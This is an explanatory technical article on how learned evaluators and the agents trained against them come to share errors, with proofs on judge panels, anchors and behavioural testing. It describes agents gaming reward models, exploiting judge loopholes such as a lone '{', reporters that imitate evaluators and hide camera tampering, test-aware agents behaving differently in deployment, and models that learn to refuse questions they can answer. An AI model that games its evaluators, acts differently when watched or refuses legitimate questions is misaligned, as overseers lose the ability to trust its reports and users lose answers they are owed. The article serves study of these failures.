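# Detecting silent misalignment when a learned evaluator and the agent it trains make the same errors

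## How an evaluator and the agent it trains come to share an error

A large language model first learns from a large amount of text (pretraining). In post-training, it writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some answers can be checked mechanically, for example by running a program's tests. Many others cannot, and people are too slow and expensive to read them all. Developers therefore use a second trained model to score answers, and often use a similar model to grade the finished system.

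A learned evaluator is any trained model that scores or judges outputs. The model that it trains or selects is the agent, and the agent's rule for choosing outputs is its policy. Target quality is what the developers want an output to have. An output's score does not match its target quality when the evaluator makes a mistake. If the agent makes the same mistake, the score stays high and the fault does not show.

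### From human comparisons to a score

One common kind of evaluator is the reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers at OpenAI showed labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They then took a language model that could already summarise, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjusted the model until its numbers fitted the labellers' choices. Write $r(x,y)$ for the number it gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. The fit assumes that

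$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log P$ for the choices the labellers made. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

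The formula uses only differences in score, so adding a constant to every score on a prompt changes nothing, as *Helping or Herding* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out. A reward model's score therefore predicts which answer a labeller would pick, and it tracks truth only as far as labellers noticed the truth. It can also fail to match what labellers prefer. OpenAI's larger reward model, for example, was biased towards length. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

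A language model can be used as a judge without the fitting step. The developer shows it a question and an answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability the model assigns to "Yes".

### Training on the score, or picking by it

With an evaluator in hand, developers train the agent to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_0$ the starting model. The KL divergence measures drift. For each answer, take the logarithm of how much likelier the agent now makes it than the starting model did, and average over the agent's answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become 20 times as likely costs $0.1 \times \ln 20$, or 0.3 points of score. The OpenAI summarisation team gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the agent's answers varied, and it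 keeps them close to the answers the reward model saw in its own training.

The penalty discourages drift towards quality and drift towards error equally. The policy that maximises the objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(r/\beta)$. If the score is split into target quality and error, $r = q + \delta$, the exponential factor becomes $\exp(q/\beta)\exp(\delta/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 20 times larger for an answer that the evaluator overrates by 0.3 points than for an equally good answer with a correct score. At $\beta = 0.05$, it is about 400 times larger. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the general result that the effect of the evaluator's error grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

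Best-of-K selection exploits the same scores without changing the agent. The agent writes K answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. According to Lambert's *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Selection also moves the output away from that of the starting model. The KL divergence between the two is about $\ln K - (K-1)/K$, which is 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this formula to compare selection with training. Training moved the output much further for the same effect, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods' optimisation pressure, which is how hard each searches for high scores.

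Suppose one answer in a hundred is bad but gets the top score. With the same agent and evaluator, the chance of ending up with such an answer rises from 1% when taking a single answer to 63% when keeping the best of 100. Gao and colleagues also analyze a milder case, where the score is target quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a higher score then raises quality and noise in proportion to their variances, so if the variances are equal, half of any gain in score is error.

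*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) separates an offset that applies to every answer on a prompt from an error that depends on the answer. The offset shifts all the candidates' scores equally, so it cannot change which one wins. The answer-dependent error can, and under the paper's assumptions it inflates the winner's score by an amount at most proportional to $\sqrt{\ln K}$, where $K$ is the number of candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises that upper bound by 73%.

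With more comparison data, a policy can drift further before the evaluator's errors dominate, but this limit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large reward model as a stand-in for the truth and found that true reward grows roughly with the square root of the drift, until the drift reaches about the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, more drift may raise the evaluator's score without improving quality. The pattern held for best-of-K selection and for directly tilting the policy towards high scores.

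### The one cell that stays silent

An evaluator and an agent share an error when the agent gives a bad answer as if it were good and the evaluator scores that answer as good. An answer can be good or bad, and a yes-or-no evaluator can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Evaluator right | Evaluator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent right** | Accepts a good answer | Rejects a good answer: a false alarm |
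| **Agent wrong** | Rejects a bad answer: a caught failure | Accepts a bad answer: silent |

Rejected answers are on record, and a developer who reads them will find both the real failures and the false alarms. Nobody has a reason to read the accepted answers, so the bad answers in the bottom right cell go unnoticed among the good ones.

Silent misalignment is a systematic departure from target quality that the checks in use score as good behaviour because the evaluator and the agent share the same error. Genuine alignment is behaviour that keeps to target quality even where the evaluator is wrong or absent. A single-layer test relies on one evaluator, or on several that share their errors. It cannot distinguish silent misalignment from genuine alignment because both pass.

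Evaluators may also tend towards silent errors, in which they accept failed work, even before an agent is trained against them. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer, reports that wrongful acceptances outnumbered wrongful rejections by three to one across its judges, and that accepting an unfinished task was every judge's most common error.

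### A worked example

Take an evaluator that accepts every right answer, and count its verdicts on 1,000 answers before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 700 | 800 |
| Wrong, rejected | 270 | 20 |
| Wrong, accepted | 30 | 180 |
| Measured failure rate | 27% | 2% |
| True accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 4.1% (30 of 730) | 18.4% (180 of 980) |

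The agent did improve, giving 100 fewer wrong answers. But rejections fell by 250, and the other 150 are wrong answers that now pass. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rose from about one in 24 to more than one in six.

The evaluator accepted 10% of the wrong answers before the agent was trained and 90% afterwards because the agent's answers changed, while the evaluator stayed the same. Developers who retested it on the old answers, a fixed audit distribution, would still measure 10%. They would find the 90% rate only by testing it on the policy-induced distribution, the outputs the agent produces after training against the evaluator.

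Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the bookkeeping as a formula. Let $a$ be true accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of right answers it rejects. The pass rate is

$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f.$$

In the example, the pass rate after training is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98$. The pass rate can exceed true accuracy by at most $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong, so this gap can be largest when the agent is weak.

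Zhou also measured a real case, in which a small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a reference solution, and trained on the verdicts. The pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed near 0.20, and the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 0.65 to 0.91. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the known solutions, the judge's scores did not inflate, which indicates that using its verdicts as the reward caused the inflation. The gap between pass rate and accuracy was this large partly because Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was 84% and the gap was under 0.09.

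### Inherited, taught or found by search

An inherited error exists before the evaluator starts training the agent, because both got it from a common source. In the two OpenAI projects, the agent and the reward model both started from a language model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. For InstructGPT, one team of about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations, made the comparisons and did the main evaluations. If those contractors had tended to mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the agent, the reward model and the final test would all have shared the error. OpenAI also brought in separate labellers who had produced no training data, which guards against the quirks of one team but not against a mistake most people make.

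Pretraining is a deeper common source. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama. One developer had trained a reward model on each, using the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to "Freedom". The underlying language models show the same preferences when they generate text. An agent and an evaluator from one model family would therefore start with the same bias. Preferring freedom to love isn't really an error, but pretraining could plausibly pass on factual or moral mistakes in the same way.

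A taught error starts in the evaluator and reaches the agent through the score. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A judge with a strict threshold rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused 98% of the former-state capital questions that it had not trained on but whose answers it had known before training. With "I don't know" blocked, it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

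In the two-by-two table, this fault started as false alarms and became silent. A refusal earns half a point, and no check counts it as a failure. Accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the fault either, since models trained with equally strict random rejections refused about as often, but on different questions. Yue and Vance established the cause by changing only the twelve verdicts, by hand, at a more lenient threshold. The refusal rate on these capitals rose from 5% to 90%.

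Training on the score in this way seems to teach the agent only patterns it can recognise. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer to one particular question, the model memorised it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. These experiments used short questions and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Yue and Vance tried one task closer to safety training, refusing certain requests, but the result was inconclusive because the judges' rejections did not cluster by kind. The flattery that OpenAI's GPT-4o showed after an update in April 2025 may be a larger-scale example of a taught error. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization* that preference data which overweights supportiveness can reinforce such behaviour.

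An error found by search occurs in outputs the starting agent seldom produces. Such an output comes up by chance during training or selection, the evaluator overrates it, and the reward makes it common. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, studied judges of mathematics answers that sometimes accept a lone "{" or the bare words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. For each pattern, they multiplied the rate at which the starting agent produces it by the rate at which the judge accepts it. Among 256 answers, a pattern that makes up 2% of the output and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about three times, while one that makes up 0.5% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about once. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest product took hold first. The pattern the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six of them.

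Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the starting agent because only 19 of 174,760 natural answers contained one. Their rule predicts which flaw the agent will exploit, but only from a list the developer already has. Other work also finds that an error's effect depends on whether the agent finds it during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty checkers, reports that a false acceptance triggered by "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, while the agent did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that errors on outputs the starting agent almost never produces barely affect training.

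Developers may repair the evaluator too late. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes how the agent moves towards answers the reward model overrates, especially where the reward model has little training data. By the time developers have retrained the reward model on those answers, the agent has moved to another area with little data.

The routes call for different precautions. Developers can look for a taught error before training by running the evaluator on answers they know to be right and counting how many it rejects for each kind of question, as Yue and Vance recommend. An error found by search may be too rare in the starting agent's output for this check to catch it. Any check that draws on the same pretraining, data or raters can miss an inherited error.

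### Neighbouring faults

Some score gaming is silent only to the evaluator used in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), agents trained against judges that did not reason before scoring earned almost the highest possible marks from those judges, but a stronger judge exposed the gaming. An agent can also learn a wrong goal from correct training scores if that goal matches target quality only in the situations that training covered. Deliberate deception means that the agent chooses outputs in order to mislead whoever checks them. It may accompany silent misalignment but need not, and nothing in Yue and Vance's results suggests that the model that stopped naming Rome was trying to fool anyone.

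## Proofs about what the scores of several evaluators can reveal

Adding more evaluators can compensate for one evaluator's blind spots if their mistakes differ. When one of five such evaluators overrates an answer, the other four usually will not, so the average score tends to be closer to target quality than a single evaluator's score. Averaging does not reduce a mistake that all five share, and Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer who has only the scores cannot tell how much shared error they contain.

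### Splitting the error

Take a panel of $J$ judges. Judges use different scales, so the developer first converts their scores to a common one, using answers set aside for that purpose. Judge $j$'s score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is then

$$r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is target quality, $b_j$ is the judge's offset for the prompt, and $e_j$ is its answer-dependent error, which averages zero over the answers the agent might give. The offset is the same for every answer to a prompt, so only the error can change which answer wins.

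Judge $j$'s error can be written as $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is the shared error, identical for every judge, and $u_j$ is judge $j$'s individual error. If $c$ and the $u_j$ are all independent of each other, and every judge's error has the same variance $\sigma^2$, then the correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho = \mathrm{Var}(c)/\sigma^2$. A correlation of 0.6 therefore means that 60% of each judge's error variance comes from the shared error.

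Averaging the scores leaves $c$ as it was and divides the variance of the individual errors by $J$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right).$$

With independent judges the variance would be $\sigma^2/J$. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as the panel's:

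$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula to give less weight to respondents who resemble one another. As the panel grows, $J_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.6 even a very large panel is equivalent to at most 1.67 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a real panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2.

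Disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean. Quality and shared error are the same in every judge's score, so both cancel when the mean is subtracted. If the judges also have equal offsets, only individual error remains:

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u) = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

Averaging reduces only the judges' individual errors, and disagreement measures only those errors if the judges have equal offsets (unequal offsets would add to disagreement). The variance of the averaged error and the expected disagreement add up to $\sigma^2$, so for judges of a given accuracy, less disagreement means a worse average. But a developer who sees low disagreement usually doesn't know $\sigma^2$, and so can't tell whether the judges are accurate or making the same errors.

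The table lists three panels of five judges. The last column gives a bound, derived below, on how much the best-scored of 100 answers is overrated on average.

| Panel | Error variance of one judge | Correlation | Variance of averaged error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of judges | Bound, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 | 1.4 |
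| Correlated errors | 1 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Accurate judges, independent errors | 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 5 | 0.9 |

Evaluators disagree with one another by the same amount in the correlated panel and the accurate panel, but the variance of the averaged error is more than eight times as large in the correlated panel. A rule for accepting a panel's scores whenever disagreement is below some threshold would therefore accept both panels or neither.

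### What selection can do with the remaining error

Suppose the panel's mean score picks one of $K$ answers. The winner's error can be no larger than the largest averaged error among the $K$ candidates, so it is enough to bound that maximum. Let $v$ be the variance of the averaged error, and assume that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that variance. For any $\lambda > 0$, the exponential of $\lambda$ times the maximum is at most the sum of the $K$ separate exponentials, and each of these averages at most $e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$. Taking logarithms gives

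$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \bar e_k\big] \le \frac{\ln K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

Minimizing the right-hand side over $\lambda$ gives a bound of $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$. For 100 candidates and five correlated judges with $v = 0.68$, the bound is 2.5 times one judge's typical error. It would be 1.4 times for five independent judges and 3.0 times for a single judge. The correlated panel therefore takes five times as much compute as one judge and lowers the bound by about a sixth.

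The winner may also be worse than the best available answer. Since it scored at least as high as that answer, its error must be larger by at least the difference in quality. The expected loss of quality is therefore at most the expected gap between the largest and smallest errors, which is at most twice the bound above.

These upper bounds are fairly loose. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. The bounds also cover a search that uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, but only if the errors still average zero and keep the same tails given everything observed so far in the search. Training an agent against the panel can break that condition, because the agent moves towards answers the judges overrate.

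*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* contains a more hopeful theorem about training on an ensemble, a set of reward models whose scores are averaged. Suppose developers draw $n$ reward models independently from a distribution of possible training runs, all scores are bounded, and the average score over all possible runs equals the true reward. As $n$ grows, an agent trained optimally on the mean of the $n$ models earns close to the true reward it would have earned if trained on the true reward. The upper bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from 4 models to 100 cuts the bound by a factor of five.

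The proof multiplies that rate by a constant that can reach $e^{20}/0.1$, nearly five billion, when scores lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1. The theorem therefore describes the limit that large ensembles approach but gives little information about an ensemble of five.

When the reward models are fine-tuned from one base model, the assumption that they are unbiased fails. The fine-tuning runs can still differ independently in their random seeds and data order. But if the base model passes on an error to all of them, the average over every possible run also contains that error. The ensemble still converges at the same rate, but to this biased mean, and the agent ends up where training on that mean would have put it.

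### Why the scores cannot reveal the shared error

The proof of the identification limit takes three steps.

1. Choose any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the answers to each prompt.
2. Define a new target quality, $q' = q + h$, and a new error for every judge, $e_j' = e_j - h$.
3. Add up the parts: $q' + b_j + e_j' = q + h + b_j + e_j - h = r_j$.

Every score is unchanged and the new errors still average zero, so the new description satisfies the same conditions as the old one. Choosing $h = c$ removes the judges' shared error and counts their joint overrating as part of quality.

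Suppose all five judges give an extra point to answers with a confident tone. Perhaps tone is worthless and the judges overrate it, or perhaps it is worth a point to the reader and the judges are right. The table of scores is the same in both cases, so anything computed from it is also the same, including disagreement, correlations between judges and the output of any statistical model fitted to it. Adding more prompts, more answers or more judges with the same habit doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

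The scores can't reveal an error that all five judges share. If only three of them reward a confident tone, their scores will differ from those of the other two, and a developer can tell from the scores that something is wrong but not which side is right.

Pairwise comparisons have the same problem. Developers often try to remove a judge's preference for long answers by adding a length term to the Bradley–Terry model. The model then gives answer $i$ the score $\theta_i + m x_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the answer's quality, $x_i$ its length and $m$ the strength of the bias. Adding $\delta x_i$ to every quality and subtracting $\delta$ from $m$ leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, tested this on 48 sets of real verdicts, replacing length with whether an answer was elaborated. Changing the assumed bias never made the fit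 worse, and using 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the bias.

Software will still report a bias estimate because it adds an assumption, typically that quality is unrelated to length. In SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to be better. After adjusting for length, the method recovered 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for right-or-wrong grades by counting. If two judges grade the same answer differently, at least one of them must be wrong, and this can be known without the answer key. Enough disagreement proves that the judges cannot all meet a stated standard of accuracy. In an example with 25 comparisons, the grades from GPT-4 and a group of humans differed so much that they could not both have been more than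 50% accurate on every type of verdict. The method never raises a false alarm, provided a correct answer key exists. However, it cannot identify which judge is wrong or detect errors that all the judges share.

### Adding an assumption or changing the comparison

The proof allows any function $h$, so an assumption that rules some functions out can make the shared error measurable. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates the judges' scores into several underlying factors and normally treats the strongest shared factor as quality. Across 12 benchmarks, this reduced the error of combined scores by up to 26.8% compared with existing methods. The assumption is plausible for ordinary answers, which vary a lot in quality. It seems less safe for an agent trained against the panel, whose answers could differ more in how well they exploit a shared error than in quality. Where the assumption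 may fail, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers, which again adds information from outside the panel.

Xu and colleagues had judges compare a terse and an elaborated version of each answer, both with the same content. Because the versions are equally good, any consistent preference between them must be bias, after allowing for the order in which the judge saw them. An analysis of the verdicts that didn't use this knowledge gave zero evidence about the size of the bias. An analysis that included which answers were paired gave 172.7 nats in the largest sets. For comparison, a difference of 3 nats means that the data are about 20 times likelier under one value than another. Both analyses used the same verdicts, so all the new information came from knowing that the paired answers were equally good. The method works only for a bias the developer has thought of and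 can vary without changing the quality of the answer.

### One anchor, two anchors, related anchors

An anchor is a measure of target quality $q$ from outside the panel, such as running the code or a careful human review. Few anchors are exact, so the anchor's reading is $q + \eta$, where $\eta$ is its error. Once offsets are removed, subtracting this reading from judge $j$'s score gives $e_j - \eta$. Every judge's measured error includes $-\eta$, so the error of a single anchor is indistinguishable from an error all the judges share.

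In the panel with independent errors, an anchor with error variance 0.5 would raise the measured variance of the averaged error from 0.20 to 0.70. The judges' errors would appear to correlate at 0.33 instead of zero, and the panel of five would appear to contain only about two independent judges. Disagreement among the judges would not change, because the anchor's error cancels along with everything else the scores have in common.

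Afrin and Shihab's repair is to measure the panel's averaged error against two anchors, multiply the two results for each answer, and average the products. With all errors centred on zero, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e-\eta_1)(\bar e-\eta_2)\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) - \mathrm{Cov}(\bar e,\eta_1) - \mathrm{Cov}(\bar e,\eta_2) + \mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2).$$

If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the three covariances are zero and only the true variance remains. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625 and an anchor error variance of 1, the estimate was 1.63 with a single anchor and 0.62 with the pair.

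If the anchors share errors with each other but not with the judges, $\mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2)$ is positive and the panel looks worse than it is. This wastes effort but doesn't hide any errors. Anchors that share the judges' error are more dangerous. Suppose both anchors contain exactly the shared error $c$ of the correlated panel in the table. Each of the three covariances is then 0.6, and the measurement is $0.68 - 0.6 - 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.08$. The correlated panel now looks as good as the accurate one, so the audit doesn't detect the shared error.

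Using one trusted anchor to check another can give a wrong answer if the trusted anchor shares the judges' error. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) simulated this with a second anchor whose error had a true correlation of 0.5 with the judges' shared error. When the trusted anchor was clean, the estimate was correct. When the trusted anchor's own correlation was 0.4, the estimate for the second fell to 0.27, and at 0.6 it fell to zero, which made the second anchor look clean when it was not.

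Sunkavalli's alternative trusts neither anchor. It uses the covariance between two judges, $V_{JJ}$, between the judges and each anchor, $V_{J1}$ and $V_{J2}$, and between the anchors, $V_{12}$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(q) = \frac{V_{JJ}V_{12} - V_{J1}V_{J2}}{V_{JJ}+V_{12}-V_{J1}-V_{J2}}.$$

The variance of the shared error is then $V_{JJ} - \mathrm{Var}(q)$, and $V_{J1} - \mathrm{Var}(q)$ shows how far the first anchor shares it. The formula requires that there is only one shared error, that all judges respond equally strongly to it and to quality, and that their remaining errors are independent. Even then, a further bias that affects judges and anchors equally is counted as quality, which is the same identification limit as before.

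These requirements are partly testable, because they imply that every pair of judges has the same covariance. Sunkavalli tested a panel of three human raters and a panel of six language models from six providers, and both failed the test. For the language models, Sunkavalli used artificial anchors built to have correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the shared error. The formula returned 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The formula is correct under its assumptions, but nobody has yet found a real panel that meets them.

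### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested their theory on five small reward models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Two small language models wrote up to 32 answers per prompt, and a Llama-based reward model served as the anchor. A panel of four judges had an effective number of about 1.5. Compared with one judge, it reduced the overstatement of the winning answer by 33% for one generator and 46% for the other, but reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. These figures come from only one panel of each kind, so the choice of judges may explain part of the difference. Relying on a single anchor is also a problem, because its own independent errors would make the judges look more alike than they are, and any errors it shares with them would make them look less alike.

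A second test avoided both problems. It used school mathematics problems with known answers and tried all 31 possible panels of the five judges. Going from one judge to five raised the share of problems on which the panel picked a correct answer by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also clearly reduced overstatement. But the plain average of all five judges picked a correct answer on only 10% of the test problems, while about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32 candidates. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores, including CARE, reliably picked better answers than the plain average. Only 3% of the agent's answers were correct and there were only 120 test problems, so the test could have missed a modest advantage.

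The two-anchor method has worked only in simulation. Afrin and Shihab compared how two learned anchors from different families ranked answers, and found a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, for which no exact check exists. Two measures of the same quality should not be negatively correlated, so at least one anchor measured quality poorly on the open-ended prompts.

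Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the method into a guarantee for the mathematics problems, using the known answers as one anchor and a reward model as the other. From 80 pairs of answers, the estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but such a small sample needed a safety margin of 0.61. In all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of candidates, the guaranteed limit on error was the largest error the scale allowed. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

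## Proofs about what an agent's behaviour under test can reveal

If judges' scores can't show whether the judges share an error, a developer might question the agent instead. The agent may have information about a flaw in its work that no judge noticed. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the problem of training a model to report such information.

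The report's example is a model that predicts what cameras will show after a course of action. A planner picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. Tampering with a camera can produce footage that looks excellent, and the model may represent the tampering internally even though no frame shows it.

Developers could add a reporter, which reads the model's internal state and answers questions about it, and reward the answers that people judge correct. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difficulty with a camera pointed at a diamond. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training: a direct translator, which reports what the model represents, and a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. While the camera works, both correctly answer that the diamond is on its pedestal. If a thief steals the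 diamond and feeds the camera a false picture, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is still there.

A simulator reproduces the errors of whoever judged its answers in training, so a final test by the same people, or by a model trained to imitate them, would not expose those errors.

### Two results about honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. Its example is an agent that answers questions about the weather from a station's report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which the developers also see. Nobody records the sunshine, but it affects the measurements, so the agent can make an informed guess about it.

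The proofs represent the agent's beliefs as a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which, with probabilities attached. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent's own model makes it the most probable answer. A football referee who believes a linesman's mistaken call and rules accordingly is honest but not truthful. An agent is robustly capable if it finds the policy with the highest expected reward under every set of conditions considered.

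Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent is sufficiently capable and its information settles the question, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty. But the evaluator can't observe the fact in question, so the reward has to depend on the evaluator's best guess.

The first of their two main results is about evaluators that make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, for some question, the agent's best guess at the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess at the truth. Every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator, meaning that it gives the answer the evaluator believes. This follows because an answer earns 1 if it matches the evaluator's and 0 otherwise, so the best policy is to give the most likely verdict, even when a different answer is more likely to be true according to the agent's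 model.

Suppose the training reports include winter, and the evaluator assumes that warm, dry days are sunny and cold days are cloudy. On a cold, dry, still day, the agent's model gives an 80% chance of sun. The honest answer, "sunny", earns nothing, while "cloudy" earns the full reward. Random mistakes need not have this effect. If an evaluator knew the weather but recorded a random fifth of its verdicts wrongly, "sunny" would match its verdict 68% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$) and would still be the best answer.

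The second result applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. It has three premises:

1. The evaluator is always right under the training conditions.
2. It is wrong under some other conditions.
3. Training is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

Under these premises, training may produce the evaluation simulator. Suppose all the training reports come from summer, when the evaluator's rule is always right. Reporting what is most likely true and matching the evaluator are different goals, but in summer the same policies achieve both. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator therefore earns full reward in training, and its answers go wrong only in winter.

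| Clear day | Summer (training) | Winter (after training) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's belief | Sunny | Cloudy |
| Honest agent's answer | Sunny | Sunny |
| Evaluation simulator's answer | Sunny | Cloudy |

An anchor could expose the simulator if training includes winter, because anyone who looks at the sky on a cold, clear day will see that its answer is wrong. If training covers only summer, even a perfect anchor applied to the training data reveals no errors, since every answer is correct. An audit of the evaluator on fixed data can similarly miss errors that occur only outside that data.

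The paper's abstract claims that no feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty, but the theorem covers only indifferent training. It shows that a simulator is possible, and it does not estimate how likely one is. The first result also assumes an agent that is optimal under every training condition, which no real agent is. The small models that Yue and Vance trained against a faulty judge mostly learned errors that followed a recognisable pattern.

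Friedl and colleagues make the developers' task easier by assuming that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This removes the problem of translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which the Alignment Research Center calls the core difficulty in *ARC's first technical report*. The simulator remains possible even without that difficulty.

### Policies that pass the same tests

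Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers what developers can conclude when an agent passes a test. Let a hypothesis $\theta$ be a full description of how an agent would behave in every possible situation. A test $E$ covers finitely many situations, and each hypothesis gives every possible set of test results $D$ a probability $P_\theta(D)$. The indistinguishability set of a hypothesis $\theta^*$ contains all the hypotheses that give the same probabilities:

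$$\mathcal{I}(E,\theta^*) = \{\theta : P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta^*}(D) \text{ for every } D\}.$$

If the set of agents that behave identically under a test includes both aligned and misaligned ones, no analysis of the test results can tell them apart. The proof is short because the theorem assumes that two hypotheses agree on everything the test covers and differ elsewhere, so they must produce the same results. Similarly, two different accounts of quality and error can explain the same table of judges' scores. The practical issue is how large the set is.

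Behaviour under test reveals less about an agent that is sensitive to being tested. An agent is sensitive in this sense if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries information about whether a test is under way, such as a phrase in the instructions or the formatting of a prompt. The signal can affect behaviour even if the agent doesn't represent it as the sign of a test.

Suppose an agent gives one of two answers to each of ten prompts. There are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible policies, and testing all ten prompts leaves only one. If the agent can detect tests, its policy must specify two answers to each prompt, one under test and one in real use. That makes $2^{20}$ policies, about a million, and the same ten tests leave 1,024 of them. Adding prompts doesn't help, because each new prompt also adds a real-use answer that the tests don't cover.

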